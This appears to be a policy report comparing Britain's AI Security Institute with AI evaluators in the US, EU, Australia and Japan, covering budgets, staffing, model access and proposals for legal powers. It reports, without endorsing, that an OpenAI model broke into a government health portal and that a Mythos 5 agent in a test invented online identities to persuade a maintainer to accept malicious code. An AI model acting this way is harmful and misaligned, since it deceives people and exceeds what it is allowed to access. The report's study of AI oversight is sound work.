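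A larger budget would not solve CAISI's other problems. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month the Trump administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

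In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. AISI has also moved closer to its head of government, but it still publishes its research, so outsiders have some chance of noticing political pressure, much more than they have with a centre that has stopped publishing.

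### The EU AI Office

The European Commission set up the EU AI Office in 2024. It is the body most unlike AISI because it enforces a law, the EU's AI Act. It supervises companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act scheduled these enforcement powers to begin in August 2026.

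AISI has to ask for all of this, and a developer can refuse. The AI Office's rights also cover models from companies that have never volunteered for testing. But its main powers apply to models that a company puts on the EU market, while AISI often gets access to a model before its release.

In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative staff as well as technologists. The Office needs this mix because its decisions to fine companies have to hold up in court. It also promotes AI research and adoption in Europe, a job the British government separated from AISI in 2023.

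The 125 should therefore be compared with AISI's total of about 200, not its 100 technical staff. Even then, the two bodies do different kinds of work. The 125 include enforcement lawyers, which AISI does not have, so the Office must have well under 125 technical evaluators. A government that wanted to combine evaluation and enforcement would need to budget for both kinds of staff.

### Australia's institute

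Australia's government announced its AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025. Its plans are unusually well documented because the department responsible, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, later released ministerial briefings under freedom of information law in *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026).

The institute is a branch of the department, with four teams. The first tracks emerging risks and harms, and the second tests advanced AI systems and does safety research. The third advises government agencies and regulators, and the fourth manages relations with those bodies and follows up on what they do about the risks. Only the second does the work that most of AISI's technical staff do. According to the briefing, the institute has no statutory powers and does not enforce anything.

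A Department of Industry, Science and Resources table gives the Australian institute's funding as A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26. *AI on a budget*, an Australian Associated Press report by Dudley-Nicholson, puts the first year's share at A$3.5 million. That leaves an average of A$8.8 million (£4.6 million) for each of the next three years. From 2029–30 the institute gets A$7.9 million a year, about 10% less than that average before inflation. But this later funding has no end date, which gives the institute a kind of security that AISI lacks.

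Officials planned to hire through ordinary public service procedures and expected recruitment to take several months. They did not copy the exemption from open competition that had let AISI hire researchers quickly. They aimed to start in-house testing of frontier AI by 30 April 2026, but in late May the department still described the institute as "currently being established". The delay may have had other causes, since the department also had to buy computer systems under the government's usual rules.

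The institute partly makes up for its small size by working with others. Its technical partners include Australia's cyber intelligence agency (the Australian Signals Directorate) and its national science agency (CSIRO), which works with the institute on alignment. The institute and the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, are studying the risks of AI agents that interact with one another. It also has agreements with frontier AI companies on safety and security.

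Australia also partners with AISI. On 25 May 2026 the two countries signed an agreement to share information on new AI capabilities and the best ways to test them, and to do joint research, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The UK government said the agreement would also allow staff exchanges. An exchange could help Australia a great deal, because one experienced tester would be a noticeable addition to such a small team.

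Australia changed its approach again after one of OpenAI's models broke into a government health statistics portal in June. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it emailed a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a new AI safety regulator.

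The planned law would require frontier AI companies operating in Australia to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep them secure during development and use, and report incidents quickly. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that failed to comply. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches.

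If Parliament passes the law, Australia will have a legal route to access models that AISI can see only with the developers' consent, although it spends less than a tenth as much on its institute. It is unclear whether the institute would carry out the independent evaluations. With its present budget it could probably test only a few models in depth, so Australia would need to give it more money, hire outside evaluators or rely on results from its partners.

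### How AISI became the yardstick

AISI was the first body of its kind. Most later institutes took the name "AI Safety Institute", which AISI gave up in 2025. They also tended to follow its basic design of a small public body that tests models and advises the government but leaves regulation to others.

Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, The Star reported. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre, an Australian think tank, helped to organise the visit and called AISI a template for other countries. When the industry minister, Tim Ayres, announced Australia's new institute, he said that the country had committed itself to the idea at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to a transcript from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Leung's visit therefore cannot have been the only reason for the institute.

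Australian politicians then used AISI to support opposite conclusions. At a Senate hearing in 2026, David Pocock, an independent senator, asked why Australia's institute would receive so much less money than the British and Canadian ones. Ayres replied that the government was setting it up "much like" those two, within the relevant department. Pocock was comparing budgets, while Ayres was comparing how the bodies were organised. Both comparisons were fair at the time, although AISI has since moved from its department to the centre of government.

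The figures in this debate were easy to misread because they covered different periods. Dudley-Nicholson's report gave Australia's funding as A$29.9 million over four years and Britain's as A$120 million a year. Australia's funding averages about A$7.5 million a year, so the British budget is 16 times as large, not four times, as a hurried reader might have thought. The report's Canadian figure covered five years, and Canada's annual funding is only about a third higher than Australia's.

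In July, Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, made a sounder comparison, between the Australian money and the £240 million from Britain's 2025 Spending Review, which both cover four years. She used the comparison to ask whether the Australian budget was enough, and reported that a much larger one had strong support at an AI safety conference in Sydney that week.

Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* argued that Australia could become a world leader in AI safety for no more than A$100 million a year. That is about £52 million, or 11 times the Australian institute's present funding, and would nearly close the gap with Britain. At about £36 per £1 million of GDP, it would be almost twice Britain's planned share for 2026–27, because Australia's economy is roughly half the size.

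In the United States, people have mostly cited AISI's budget to show how little CAISI receives, as TIME did in 2025 and The Star did later. The comparison helps those who want a larger CAISI. But Britain has never published an estimate of what AISI's testing alone costs, so the Institute for Progress's method of costing CAISI's tasks one by one gives Congress a better basis for choosing a figure.

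## Whether other governments could or should match the UK

Any large economy could afford £60 million a year for an AI evaluator. But Britain also had advantages that funding alone can't provide, and in September 2026 AISI temporarily lost the most important one, early access to new American models.

### The conditions that helped Britain

Rishi Sunak's personal support got the AI Security Institute started, and the institute still lists "backing from No. 10" among its resources. Other governments can't get that kind of support by spending more, but Japan's prime minister has shown some interest. Japan plans to expand its own AI Safety Institute to around 200 people, a size comparable to the British one, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*, a legal briefing. The Japanese institute had only about 30 staff when the government drafted a plan to double that number "immediately", The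 Legal Wire reported. Sixty would still be less than a third of the British institute's workforce. The draft also promised subsidies to small companies for adopting AI, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. Like Britain in 2023, Japan is funding safety as part of a plan to spread the technology.

AISI also had many AI researchers close by. Google DeepMind is based in London, and one of AISI's research directors, Pawan Mudigonda, came from the company. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point to think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and firms such as Apollo Research and Faculty AI, part of an industry with 12,500 jobs. They credit AISI and the Bletchley summit with the industry's growth, although Faculty and the Centre are older than both. Canada and France have strong clusters in Montreal and Paris. A government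 without such a cluster can fund university posts or pay researchers to move, but that takes years.

Giving an evaluator freedom over pay and hiring costs very little, since a government only has to relax its own rules. Britain let AISI pay technical allowances and appoint specialists without open competition, whereas Australia planned to recruit through its ordinary procedures. The main difficulty is political, because ministers have to defend the exception to other public employees.

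Computing is the easiest condition to buy, because a new evaluator can rent it from a cloud company.

Testing whether AI models could help with weapons or cyberattacks requires help from security agencies. AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, and the two have published joint guidance on preparing for attacks that use frontier AI. Australia's institute has a similar partner in the Australian Signals Directorate. Countries with small agencies, or without close intelligence allies, will have less classified information to draw on. A budget can pay for secure offices and vetting, but agencies also have to trust a new institute before they share information with it.

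### Access to American models

AISI sees models early because developers choose to share them. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes voluntary work that Anthropic and OpenAI did with both AISI and CAISI in 2025. In 2026 the US government began to intervene in who could use the companies' models.

Anthropic let AISI test two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, before their launch. A peer said in a Lords debate reproduced by Westminster Brief that in June, soon after the launch, President Trump gave the company less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not a US citizen. Another peer said the Americans had acted because of security flaws, and the minister said both models had become unavailable worldwide. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July the administration was deciding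 which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

AISI lost its early access in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute. The administration wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026).

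On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days. The 17 days run from the newspaper reports of the request to those of its withdrawal, so the real gap was probably longer.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, links an American executive order to the US government's claim to assess new models before anyone else. Canada or Japan could spend as much as Britain and still have to wait for Washington to finish its assessment. They would also have to persuade developers that their tests were worth the trouble. A large budget helps because it pays for testers who find things the company missed, but a new institute also needs a record of keeping companies' secrets.

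### What a team of 20 might cost

A government that wants a smaller version of AISI can estimate the cost from the British figures. AISI lists its annual funding as £66 million and has about 100 technical staff, which works out to £660,000 per technical staff member with all costs included. At that rate, a team of 20 would cost about £13 million a year.

The £660,000 is far more than it costs to employ a researcher, because it also covers AISI's other staff, computing, contractors and grants. If technical staff cost £200,000 each and the 100 or so others £100,000 each, the payroll would be £30 million, leaving £36 million for everything else. AISI publishes no such breakdown, so the estimate for a smaller team depends on guesses about how AISI spends the rest.

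| Assumption | Cost per technical employee | Team of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| £66m shared among 100 technical staff | £660,000 | £13.2m |
| AISI really has 130 technical staff | £508,000 | £10.2m |
| £10m goes on grants, and the new team gives none | £560,000 | £11.2m |
| No grants, and £16m of AISI's other costs are fixed | £1.2m | £24m |

Even a small evaluator needs a director, secure computer systems, legal agreements with developers and a basic set of private tests. These fixed costs don't shrink with the team. In the last row, £40 million of AISI's budget varies with the number of technical staff, at £400,000 each, and fixed costs are £16 million. A new institute with 20 technical staff, one-fifth as many as AISI, would need £8 million for them plus the full £16 million. The total of £24 million is more than a third of AISI's budget.

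The £24 million is probably too high, because Inspect and AISI's published engineering guide save a newcomer some fixed costs. But AISI also uses public computing that its £66 million does not cover, and another government might have to pay for that. A range of £10 million to £20 million seems reasonable. The Institute for Progress put a minimal American centre at about £20 million, the top of that range.

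The institutes in Singapore, Canada and Australia each have about £5 million a year, half the low end of the range. That would cover 20 salaries and leave very little for the staff to work with.

### Arguments for matching AISI

"Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Sunak said in the interview that The Star republished. He thought democratic institutions should check them. His argument supports having at least one government evaluator, but whether every country needs its own depends on how far governments can rely on one another's results. AISI shares a lot of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so a government outside that group has to take its conclusions on trust or do without them.

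Another team may also catch what AISI misses. If two teams each had a 70% chance of finding a dangerous weakness in a model and worked independently, at least one would find it 91% of the time. But teams that run the same tests on the same software will tend to miss the same things, so a close copy of AISI would add less than an institute with its own methods.

Some countries need tests that Britain has little reason to run. A safeguard that works in English might fail in Thai or Swahili, and national institutes have jointly tested how AI performs in different languages. Attackers may also target power grids or payment systems that are unfamiliar to British testers. Running these tests takes native speakers and local experts, but not 100 technical staff.

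In the Lords debate in June, Lionel Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, also said the Americans would restrict access to their models again. He wanted Britain to train its own model, which he thought would cost millions of pounds rather than billions of dollars. Other governments could use the same reasoning to justify having their own testers. If they relied on AISI and it lost access, or if British ministers stopped sharing its results, they would have nobody of their own who understood the newest models.

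The events of September weaken this argument. AISI was the best-funded body of its kind and still lost early access, so a large budget does little to protect a country against a decision in Washington. It offers more protection against losing British help, because a country with its own team can at least test any model that the public can buy or download.

Open-weight models make such a team more useful. British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warn in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Chinese developers are releasing more of these models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control once released. They are also only months behind closed frontier models at hacking. An institute with enough computing power to run them can find out what attackers will be able to do without anyone's permission.

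### Arguments for specialising and pooling

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count AISI-like organisations in ten other countries. If each spent £60 million a year, together they would spend £600 million, largely on similar tests of the same few models. In AISI's founding paper, DSIT said that the institute would work with existing organisations to avoid duplication and concentrate on research that nobody else could or would do. DSIT also said that the institute planned to share results with other countries where companies would deploy the models, when this was safe. If AISI shares its results, its partners have less need to repeat its work.

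Ten institutes of AISI's size would also need at least 1,000 technical staff. The founders of Resolution thought that even their non-profit, with at most 80 staff, might worsen the existing shortage. But the institutes would not all compete for the same people. A researcher in Tokyo who would never move to London might join a Japanese institute, so more people would work on AI safety for governments.

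Developers might tire of so many testers. If ten institutes each tested models from three companies, they would need 30 separate agreements, each with its own security checks, and a company that plans to launch a model in two weeks can't prepare it for ten teams. It would help if developers and evaluators used the same names for levels of access, as RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends. "Black-box" testers can only send prompts and read the replies, "white-box" testers can examine the model's inner workings, and "grey-box" access lies in between. The paper also warns against letting security concerns hinder essential safety tests.

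Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI itself should specialise in work where it adds something unique. They say it should not overstretch its technical staff, for example by becoming a research funder, although it has already run three grant schemes. They suggest that it help develop ways to verify claims about AI and to identify and trace AI agents. The risk of overstretching is greater for an institute with 20 technical staff than for AISI, which has 100. A smaller institute could choose one or two subjects, such as a group of languages or the security of one industry, and rely on its partners for the rest.

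Governments can also pool their money. Singapore, Canada and Australia together spend about £15.5 million a year. At AISI's cost per head, that would pay for one team of 23 technical staff instead of three teams of seven to nine. The international network of institutes, which governments agreed to launch at the Seoul summit in 2024, already runs joint tests, but each member pays for its own staff. The Alignment Project is closer to pooling, since the Canadian and Australian institutes backed it.

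Pooling also has weaknesses. Governments share secret intelligence only with close allies, so the most sensitive tests would probably stay national. If every member relies on AISI's access, they all lose access when AISI does, as would have happened in September. Pooling therefore works better when several members have their own agreements with developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could act as an "honest broker" in technical research because it belongs to neither AI superpower, but it still depends on one of them for most of the models it tests.

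For most governments, a specialised team of about 20 with good partners looks like better value than a copy of AISI. Japan has a stronger case for a larger team because its economy is about the size of Britain's and few foreign testers speak Japanese.

### What a larger budget would not change

Some critics think size is the wrong thing to compare, because AISI can't make a company hand over a model or stop it from releasing one. In the June debate a peer said AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch. The peer said some of these could have let users extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic went ahead with the release anyway. The minister did not dispute this, but replied that AISI had tested the models and that the government had advised companies and regulators on how to protect themselves.

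The exchange doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong. AISI's experts have found a way past the safeguards of every system they have tested, so a rule against releasing any model with a known weakness would block all of those systems. But Anthropic decided how much risk was acceptable, and people who had never dealt with the company would bear some of that risk.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. More money would not solve these problems or two others. AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, so they may struggle to explain why a model behaves as it does. Other scientists also cannot check the research that AISI keeps private, even when it has good reasons for doing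 so.

An evaluator with twice as many testers would find more weaknesses but have no more power to get them fixed. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* compares AISI to an excellent fire alarm in a building that still needs sprinklers and fire exits.

Size still matters, because a regulator with strong powers and no testers would have to rely on evidence from the companies it regulates. A government comparing itself with Britain should count its technical staff, but also ask whether those staff have a right to see models before release and what happens when they find something dangerous.

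### Calls for legal powers, 2025 and 2026

Campaigners wanted to give the powers to AISI itself. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposed making it an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards on frontier developers. A public petition, Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body*, asked for AISI to have legal authority to evaluate models before release and block any that posed a threat. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* was more cautious. It suggested a frontier AI regulator might eventually be needed, but noted disagreement about whether to create one while safety standards were immature. It said ministers could hold powers in the meantime.

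UK ministers said in 2025 that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use. Feryal Clark gave this answer in July, and Baroness Lloyd of Effra repeated it to a peer in October, in a reply headed "AI Security Institute". Under this approach, a financial regulator oversees a bank's chatbot, but nobody regulates the underlying model.

Ritchie accepts that this works for many everyday uses of AI. But only the developer can make a model resist misuse, so he thinks it makes more sense to require this of a few developers once than of thousands of their customers. He compares it with road safety, where the law covers both how people drive and whether their cars have seat belts. Some harms also involve no regulated business, as when someone uses a model to help make a biological weapon.

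By the summer of 2026 ministers had become less firm. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing in evidence to Parliament on 8 July but said legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. He noted that AISI already had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House's request became public eleven weeks later.

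The Commons committee's report, published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in Britain's framework, including no legal right to see models and no power to restrict or halt their deployment. The committee also found no duty to report incidents, no independent verification of companies' safety claims and too little protection for whistleblowers. Its members came from three parties, so the report is some evidence that support for new laws extends beyond Labour.

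Anyone who drafts such a law will have to define what the testers test. As eWEEK points out, the same model can be a chatbot or an agent with tools, logins and internet access. In one of AISI's hacking evaluations that July, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities and tried to persuade one of them to approve the code. The attempt failed, but a test that only sent questions to Mythos 5 would not have revealed this behaviour.

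### Whether voluntary status secures access

The best argument against giving AISI legal powers is that companies might then tell it less. The minister in the June debate came close to making this argument when she said that developers respected AISI and "that is why it has early access". But she attributed that access to the institute's reputation, which it could keep if Parliament gave it powers.

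Ritchie takes seriously the more specific worry that companies would share less with AISI if a regulator could use the information against them. He proposes keeping AISI and the regulator separate, with strict limits on what passes between them. He argues that companies already trust AISI not to pass confidential information to the existing competition and communications regulators. His solution would not work under ControlAI's plan, because AISI would be the regulator.

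He also expects voluntary access to fail when the country needs it most. Companies now get a useful service for free, and AISI's findings on Mythos advertised the model's abilities as much as its risks. As models become more dangerous, a warning from AISI could help someone sue the developer for negligence, so the developer might prefer not to receive one.

The dispute in September does not settle the argument. Anthropic apparently withheld Mythos 5.1 because the American government wanted to see new models first, and AISI lacked the powers to prevent it. A British law might not have prevented it either, since, as the committee acknowledged, most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction.

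Parliament could still make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. A company given conflicting orders by Washington and London would probably obey Washington and delay its British launch. The delay would keep British customers from using an untested model, but AISI would know nothing about the model, and attackers abroad could use it against Britain.

Ritchie discusses a similar objection, that a ban in Britain would not stop a pandemic that began with a model used elsewhere. He thinks it has some force for the most severe risks. It has much less force for a chatbot that users can easily draw into sexual conversations with children, because Britain can keep such a product out whatever other countries do.

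Smaller countries have less to bargain with. If Singapore or Canada alone insisted on its own test before release, developers might launch there last. The European Union's market is hard for companies to ignore, and Australia plans to require independent evaluation by law. Countries that accepted one another's tests would have more influence together, and each developer would have to go through testing only once.
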